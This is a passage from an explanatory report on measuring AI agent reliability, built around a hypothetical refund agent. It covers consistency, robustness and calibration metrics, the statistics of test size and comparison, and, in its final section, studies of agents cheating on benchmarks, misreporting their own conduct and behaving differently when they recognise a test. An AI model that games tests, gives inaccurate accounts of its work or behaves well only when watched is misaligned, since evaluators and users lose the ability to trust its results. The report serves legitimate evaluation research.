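The score for the order of actions can't replace a check for forbidden sequences. Suppose the agent usually looks up the customer's order, checks their identity, pays and sends a message. A run that checks identity before looking up the order differs in two of four positions, so it scores 0.5. A run that pays before checking identity also scores 0.5, but only the second run breaks the retailer's rule.

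**Robustness.** The researchers tested sensitivity to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each request five ways, keeping the meaning but adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The kettle request might become "kettle came smashed, can i get my 48 back pls". They tested sensitivity to the environment by changing details such as field names and time formats, so that "14:00" became "2:00 PM". If the refund agent succeeded on 96% of normal requests and 90% of reworded ones (invented figures), its prompt score would be 0.90 / 0.96, or about 0.94.

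In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error. A call that failed had up to three retries, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70% in turn. The test is fairly mild, because only about 2% of calls fail permanently (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

The published procedure also leaves out calls that take effect but appear to fail. This matters a great deal for refunds, because a real payment system may move the money and then lose the confirmation, and an agent that tries again would pay the customer twice. The retailer should add this case to its own tests.

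**Predictability.** After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely these ratings match the agent's actual success rate, and discrimination measures how well they separate successes from failures. If the refund agent gave 96% confidence on every request and handled 96% correctly, its calibration would be perfect, but the ratings wouldn't help the retailer decide which requests to send to staff, because failures and successes would have the same rating. The retailer would also need to ask for the rating before the payment, when staff can still stop it.

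**Safety.** GPT-4o also checked the traces for broken rules. The rules for customer service covered identity checks, correct payment amounts, unauthorised changes, other customers' personal data and attempts to talk the agent out of its policy. Each violation had a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity, and a task with several violations received the weight of the most severe one.

### Why safety stays outside the average

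The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used to measure predictability. The researchers left out safety because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Instead, they set a separate, hard constraint against any decline in safety.

Figures from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the study's results, show how this would happen. One agent breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, and the average severity of those tasks is 0.53. The formula for safety is

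safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

which gives 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or about 0.97. This is higher than the agent's overall reliability of 0.86, so including safety in the average would raise its score. At the retailer's invented volume, a 6% violation rate would mean 600 broken rules a week.

### What the Princeton study found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

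The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers built the scores. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest accuracy scores 0.69 for reliability because it fails consistently and handles altered conditions about as badly as normal ones. Most models were already close to the maximum on the fault and environment tests, so they had little room to improve. The individual metrics are therefore more informative than the overall score.

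Outcome consistency was 0.81 to 0.87 for the four most accurate agents and 0.55 to 0.80 for the others. The researchers still consider these scores low. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents chose similar types of action in each run but often in a different order.

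Rewording the tasks caused many models more trouble than technical faults did, especially on GAIA. The researchers think rewording matters less on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a reworded question may start an entirely different web search.

Contrary to the general pattern, recent models were better calibrated, particularly Claude models, and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. The rule-breaking results rely on GPT-4o as the judge, however, and judges of a similar generation have missed most forbidden changes in other customer-service tests.

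Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. On GAIA, discrimination barely improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it generally rose, but most models' stated confidence was still no better than chance at picking out the runs to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.54 for discrimination, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A retailer that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff should test discrimination directly.

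Faulty tasks can distort these measures. Removing the 24 faulty tasks from the 50 airline tasks raised accuracy and improved predictability and safety for almost every agent. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, because an agent can fail a badly graded task in the same way every time.

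The researchers also had to correct their formula for outcome consistency. The original gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded about half the time. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.36. An earlier summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but those figures predate the correction.

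In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 models. The newest from each company were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no results for Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the home page of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the team has stopped adding models to its main leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. The newer studies of repeated runs fill part of this gap, but they mostly measure consistency rather than robustness or stated confidence.

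### Advice to NIST

The team used an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, to comment on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. NIST's draft presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because without them nobody can tell whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time.

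It also recommends that evaluators test agents under altered conditions, ask them for their confidence, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Reports should give the variation between runs for each task and should not present a single run as proof of reliability. The comment adds that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person reviews but too low for one that acts alone. The refund agent acts alone on most requests, so it needs the higher standard.

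### Objections and replies

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability should be measured separately from capability, even as agents improve. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, but according to the paper, current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

If runs are independent, an agent with an average success rate of *m* must have a pass^5 between *m*⁵ and *m*. At 80%, this range is 33% to 80%, with the erratic agent at the bottom and the steady agent at the top. At 99%, the range is only 95% to 99%, so an agent that is accurate enough must also be consistent.

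The evidence from newer models is mixed. The leading models' small losses in *APIFlow-Bench* support the objection, at least for tasks they usually solve. On the harder tasks of *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of runs but solved only 48% of tasks five times in a row. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee robustness, because an agent that does well on a benchmark may still fail when a customer words the request differently.

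Rabanser and colleagues think agents would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering in high-stakes autonomous work, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. For the retailer, 99.9% would mean ten failures a week and 99.999% about one every ten weeks. They acknowledge they could be wrong. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

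Variation between runs can be useful. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries several approaches may find a solution that it would miss by repeating one. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A team that can check several attempts might prefer Opus 5.5, while one that needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

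The Princeton researchers reply that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. The retailer might ignore the order of harmless lookups and the exact wording of messages, but it should not accept variation in who gets paid.

The study's evidence is also narrow, covering two benchmarks with one scaffold each. A different scaffold could change the results. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The researchers acknowledge the limited coverage and plan to test more advanced scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, but they fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it.

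They advise organisations to build tests from their own cases. The retailer could start by running each of its 300 cases five times under normal conditions and once with each kind of change. It could then review the results separately for common, rare and high-harm requests.

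## How many tests are enough

If the retailer runs each of its 300 cases five times, the 1,500 results are not independent, because the five runs of a case share the same customer, order and correct outcome. Whether 300 cases are enough also depends on what the retailer wants to know, because ruling out a rare harm takes far more tests than estimating an average success rate.

### Sampled tasks and repeated runs

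A test score can miss the agent's true success rate for two reasons. The sampled tasks may be easier or harder than the agent's normal work, and the agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two in one formula:

variance of the score = (*V*_tasks + *V*_runs / *K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* the number of runs per task. *V*_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and *V*_runs measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

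If an agent passes 90% of 200 tasks, with one run each, *V*_tasks and *V*_runs add up to 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so the standard error is √(0.09 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The interval extends about 4 points either side of 90%. At the hypothetical retailer's volume, that is about 580 to 1,420 failures a week.

Running the same tasks more times reduces only the *V*_runs part of the variance. The table assumes an equal split between *V*_tasks and *V*_runs, which is invented.

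| Test | Total runs | 95% interval around 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, once each | 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 200 tasks, five times each | 1,000 | ±3.2 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | No limit | ±2.9 points |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

Using 1,000 runs on new tasks gives a much narrower interval than using them to repeat old ones. If an agent always got the same result on a given task, repeats would not narrow the interval at all. Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency.

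Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each ten times on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

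These numbers do not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because every run used the same 500. One agent averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Miller's formula gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points for a single run, so variation between runs accounted for only about a quarter of the total variance. Thirty-six runs might show that one agent is a point better on those 500 tasks, but not that it is better at repairing software in general.

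Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier scores. At a temperature of zero, one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, and its results were no steadier. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose because the tester would be measuring a different system from the one in use.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of tasks in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the tasks that could have been in it. Repeated runs can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy more and more precise, but an uncertainty interval for generalised accuracy also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

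The retailer needs to know the agent's generalised accuracy to decide whether to release it, because customers will send requests that differ from the 300 test cases. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a regression test that checks whether an update has broken any of those cases.

Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

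AI 800-3 also recommends generalised linear mixed models, which other sciences have long used. In a simple version, if *p* is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did.

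Mixed models can also show where the variation comes from. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, results were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore be more useful for the table task, and adding runs would be more useful for the logic task.

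The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution. The evidence also comes from models answering questions, not agents using tools. A retailer with one agent can follow Miller's simpler recommendation to average the runs of each case, then calculate the standard error from the case averages. With a stratified sample, it should do this within each stratum before combining the results.

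### Related cases and small groups

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent, which rewritten versions of the same case are not. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1 / *n*²) × the sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores of two different cases in the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of such cases. If cases in a group tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

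For groups of equal size, a tester can estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the group size and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. If 30 cases are each written in ten versions and the correlation is 0.5 (an invented figure), the resulting 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The confidence interval around a 90% score then widens from ±3.4 points to ±8.0.

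This mistake appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found standard errors 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluation pipelines. Its own tests use several paraphrases of each question, so the tester repeatedly draws questions at random, keeping all the paraphrases of each one together, and measures how much the score changes.

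Small groups cause a different problem, because the rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with a known success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for success rates, or a simple Bayesian interval.

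The usual formula and the Wilson interval differ most when an agent passes every case. The refund specification has 20 cases in which a message tells the agent to ignore its rules. If the agent handles all 20 correctly, the usual formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Clustered standard errors also performed badly in small simulations, so a correction cannot fully make up for having few original cases.

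### Ruling out rare harm

If an agent breaks a rule at rate *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm under study. For more than about 30 runs, the formula gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

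| Random runs with no violation | Upper 95% bound | Violations a week at 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

After 300 clean runs, the agent could still break the rule about 100 times a week. Lowering the upper bound on its violation rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one of them breaks the rule.

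Tests that produce no harmful outputs are even less informative about rarer harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how well 520 trials can distinguish a harm rate from a rate half as high. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, a run with no harmful outputs is only 1.03 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely favours that rate. A single harmful output would be almost twice as likely at the higher rate.

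The retailer's 300 cases are not a random sample, so the calculation is different. Its 100 high-harm cases represent only about 100 requests a week. If the agent pays no impostors or new accounts in those cases, the upper bound is 2.95% of 100 requests, or about three such payments a week. That is a much lower bound than 300 random runs could give, provided the retailer is right about how many dangerous requests it receives.

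However, the rule against paying before an identity check applies to every request. If all the violations occur in common requests, 100 clean runs on those requests could still miss a violation rate of up to 2.95%, or about 270 of the 9,000 common requests each week. The retailer should add many more common cases if it wants a strong bound for this rule.

Repeating a few cases does not help much. An agent that always falls for one trick can pass all 300 runs if none of them includes that trick.

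The number of tests needed also depends on how reliably the grader detects violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing medical harms, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before interpreting a report of zero events. If the refund grader detects only half of all violations, 300 runs with no detected violations put the upper bound on the violation rate at about 2%, not 1%.

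The test cases must also resemble live ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which an agent never completes any step of a dangerous task. Applying such a result to live use requires the transport assumption, which the test itself does not check. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in live use than in the test, whatever has happened earlier.

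The results also show how much repeated attempts matter. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps and the agent fails ten tests of each. Testers can then be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only up to ten attempts if it keeps its progress after a failure.

Fraudsters can also try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of tricking the refund agent, 20 independent attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success. A fraudster who learns from each refusal may do better, so the retailer should test the agent against persistent customers and limit the number of attempts in live use.

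### Comparing two versions

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%, and the retailer wants 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each version runs a separate random sample, the number of tasks per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²

or about 680. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the false-alarm risk and the power. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

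The retailer needs fewer tasks if both versions run the same ones, because a task that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. Suppose the update breaks 8% of tasks and fixes 3%. The variance of the difference is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05², or 0.1075, about half what it would be if each version ran a separate sample of tasks. The retailer therefore needs about 340 tasks, each run on both versions.

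These invented figures agree with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Across many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions was about as large as the variance for one model alone. Wang also found that in these comparisons, variation between runs was typically larger than variation between questions, so averaging several runs can help a lot. Without pairing results by question or averaging runs, two models had to differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to be told apart. Using both methods reduced this to between two and four points.

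The simplest paired test counts only the cases whose result changed. If an update breaks 24 of the retailer's 300 cases and fixes nine, 33 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 1.4% of the time, so the update probably made the agent worse. If it breaks eight and fixes ten, a split at least as uneven would occur by chance 81% of the time, so the test provides almost no evidence of an overall change.

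### Showing that the agent is not much worse

A retailer that wants to replace staff with an agent may accept a slightly lower success rate in return for faster service. It can set the largest drop it would accept, called the margin, and use a non-inferiority test to check whether the true drop is likely to be smaller.

Suppose the agent handles 91% of one sample of 400 requests correctly, staff handle 93% of another 400, and the margin is five points (all invented figures). The one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference is

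(0.91 − 0.93) − 1.645 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 400 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 400)

This comes to −0.02 − 0.032, or about −5.2 points. The agent narrowly fails because a loss of more than five points remains plausible.

Despite this result, the agent may be acceptable, and it may even be better than staff. The two-sided 95% interval runs from −5.8 to +1.8 points. Because it includes zero, a conventional test would show "no significant difference", which a manager could easily mistake for evidence that the agent and staff are equally good. With a small enough sample, even a terrible agent could get that result.

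If the true rates are 91% for the agent and 93% for staff, the retailer needs about 1,010 requests in each sample for an 80% chance of passing. If both rates are 93%, about 320 are enough. Giving staff and the agent the same requests would help here too. Suppose that, out of 400 shared requests, the agent alone fails on 20 and staff alone fail on 12. The scores still differ by two points, but the lower bound is −4.3, so the agent passes.

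The retailer should choose the margin before seeing the results and work out how many extra failures it would allow. A five-point margin would allow 500 more failures a week, which may be too many even if the statistics are sound. Critical failures need a separate limit whatever the margin.

Medical researchers sometimes combine non-inferiority with the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study designed to include 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the upper bound on the rate of such problems would be 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases in any such population, so they added comparison groups and a non-inferiority limit.

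### Stopping a test early

A fixed test runs every planned case, even if the answer is obvious after a few. Sequential testing stops once the evidence is strong enough. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester chooses an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, such as 90% and 80%. Each run then changes a running total:

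- A pass adds ln(0.80 / 0.90), or −0.118.
- A failure adds ln(0.20 / 0.10), or +0.693.

Suppose the tester allows a 5% risk of rejecting an acceptable agent and a 10% risk of accepting an unacceptable one. The tester accepts the agent if the total falls to −2.25 and rejects it if the total reaches 2.89. Twenty straight passes are enough to accept the agent, and five straight failures to reject it. If the true pass rate is exactly 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same risks.

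*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an open-source library that applies this method to regression tests for agents. An agent passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and the agent needs more runs. With a required rate of 85%, a score of 90% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200.

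The main experiment covered short tasks in e-commerce, customer support and code generation. Bhardwaj tested ten combinations of model and task type, with 25 repetitions of each testing method. A fixed test used 100 runs and cost $0.287 on average. The sequential test used 22 runs and cost $0.064, a saving of 78%.

But every agent passed every run, so with no regressions to detect, the experiment could not show that the sequential test catches them as often as the fixed one. The perfect scores also help explain why the sequential test needed fewer runs, because it accepts an agent soonest when the agent never fails. For an agent near the boundary between passing and failing, it would save closer to half the runs.

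AgentAssay can also compare "behavioural fingerprints", sets of numbers that summarise each trace by describing, for example, which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what it cost. Bhardwaj reports that this method had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour with about 20 runs. Tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, so the changes it detected may have been harmless.

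The full system's reported saving of 100% comes from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. This is useful for checking old traces against a new rule. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it can't replace a regression test of an update, because the new version has no traces yet.

The calculations also assume independent runs with a constant success rate. Cached answers or a model update during the test would break this assumption. AgentAssay repeats the same scenario, so an early pass shows little about other tasks. A retailer estimating success across all refunds should run different cases in random order, because if it ran the easy ones first, the test could stop before reaching a hard one.

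### Repeated looks and many metrics

An ordinary significance test does not account for early stopping. If a tester checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first difference with *p* < 0.05, the overall risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The retailer whose agent narrowly failed the non-inferiority test would similarly raise its risk of wrongly passing the agent if it added 50 cases to each sample and repeated the test.

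Testers who want to check results before a test ends can plan for it by setting a much stricter significance threshold for the early check. *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials* describes a medical trial that uses *p* < 0.001 for this purpose. This adds so little risk of a false alarm that the final analysis needs no correction.

Testing many metrics also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an update changes nothing, 20 independent metrics tested at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Holm's method limits this risk to 5%. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. If the two smallest are 0.002 and 0.004, only the first counts as significant.

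The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this automatically. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. This method suits a search for problems to investigate, where a few false alarms do little harm.

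Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At Meta's pace of about eleven test runs a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about four a week even if nothing had changed. A team can reduce them by using a stricter threshold or by confirming each alarm with new runs.

If a release rule requires the agent to pass every check, the retailer needs no correction to guard against releasing a bad agent, because extra checks don't make it easier for one to pass. However, each extra check gives a good agent another chance to fail. A good agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks will pass all of them only 36% of the time.

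## When agents cheat on tests or recognise them

An agent can pass a well-built test without having the ability the test measures. The model may have learned the answers in training, the agent may take a shortcut during the test, or it may behave differently because it recognises the test. These problems can occur even when the answer key is right, and running more cases does not remove them.

| Threat | Example for the refund agent | Usual effect on the result |
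|---|---|---|
| Contamination: test material in the training data | The model trained on the test cases and their correct results | The score is too high on those cases and does not carry over to new ones |
| Shortcut during the test | The agent finds the expected refund in a file left in the test system | The score is too high if the run counts as a pass, but may be too low if it counts as a failure |
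| Evaluation awareness | The agent checks identity more carefully because every customer is called "Test User" | Broken rules usually look rarer than they are, but can look more common |

### Answers learned in training

Contamination raises a model's score in proportion to the share of tasks it has memorised. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 70% of unfamiliar tasks and has memorised the answers to a representative tenth of a benchmark. It will score 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100%, or 73%, and rank above a better model that scores 72% without memorised answers.

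OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how testers can look for contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three companies across 15 turns for each task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and adapted its approach to the replies. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

This method can show that a model has seen a task, but not how many points that added to its score. However, OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they knew details that the tests required but the descriptions omitted. A control group makes such evidence stronger. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites research in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. Skilful guessing would not easily explain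 the difference.

### Shortcuts during the test

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a review of past test traces at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators built it. The definition depends on what the evaluator intended, so a model can cheat without knowing it is breaking a rule.

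CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In the first, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example on the internet. This can happen even with tasks written after the model's release, so it is a separate problem from contaminated training data. In the second, the agent passes the automated grading without doing the task.

Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. Agents found answers online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer code in at least 0.1% of runs and bypassed checks in at least 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed a server by a generic method instead of using the intended weakness. That version had only 15 tasks, some of them unpublished, and several models found the same loopholes.

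Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. According to CAISI, every model tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, and none of the guesses were right. Human reviewers confirmed each successful case, but the review may have missed others. The traces came from tests run for other purposes, with different models on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or benchmarks fairly.

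*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. Agents had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, which they could hack only within stated limits. A model then reviewed each run for actions outside those limits, and AISI compared the model's verdicts with cases that people had identified.

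Every model tried to cheat in some runs, although no prompt encouraged it. Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training. One model was mistakenly given an impossible task, and its attempts extended to systems outside the test.

The models' accounts of their own conduct were unreliable. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

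AISI counted attempts to cheat, which does not measure how much cheating would change a score. METR (2026) reports an extreme example of such a change in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly.

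### Audits of popular benchmarks

In 2026, several teams looked for such weaknesses in widely used benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten agent benchmarks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The audit shows what a determined attacker could do, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary agents exploit these flaws.

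Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without telling the reviewer which runs had passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

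The agent had therefore passed about 55% of all tasks by retrieving the answer. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently pass about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieval. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another leading model, which had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks and still passed 237 of them after the researchers blocked the source. Some of the remaining passes may reflect memorised answers, which isolating the agent cannot prevent.

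Shortcuts can also change which model ranks first. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points under normal conditions and trailed it by 4.5 points under isolation. Cursor has an interest in promoting its private benchmark, but these results count against its own product.

The rate of cheating varies too much for one study's figure to apply elsewhere. In two studies with different setups, Opus 4.8 looked up the fix online in 57% of Cursor's runs, while Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of runs when Dan and colleagues left the network open. Jain also notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the agent to work without stopping.

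Sometimes the agent's developer cheats. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed one entry whose developer had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent. Its new rules require traces for all passing runs, and a model judge checks the traces for shortcuts. A run scores zero if the agent found a shortcut, and the whole submission is removed if the developer cheated.

### Models that recognise a test

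Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Researchers can look for it in what the model writes or in its internal activity, but the two methods often give different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights. In all six, a simple measure of internal activity distinguished test questions from real conversations, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

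The internal signal may partly reflect the format of the questions. Heidari and colleagues compared ordinary chats with benchmark items, which differ in format as well as in whether they are tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detection often followed benchmark format. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured 15 models and found stronger awareness in larger ones, so the problem may grow.

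Some researchers think models' awareness of being tested already undermines safety tests. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This suggests that its good conduct partly depended on recognising the test, although suppressing features can also disrupt a model in other ways.

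Removing a model's statements that it is being tested does not necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in deployment. They replaced every passage of reasoning in which they detected awareness of being tested. The difference between tests and deployment was still 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one.

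There is also evidence that awareness of being tested often has little effect, or has effects that testers can bound. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found only one statistically significant correlation out of 15 between measures of detection, behaviour and controllability. This is weak evidence of a small effect, since a study can miss real correlations. The paper also warns that benchmark scores may be too optimistic.

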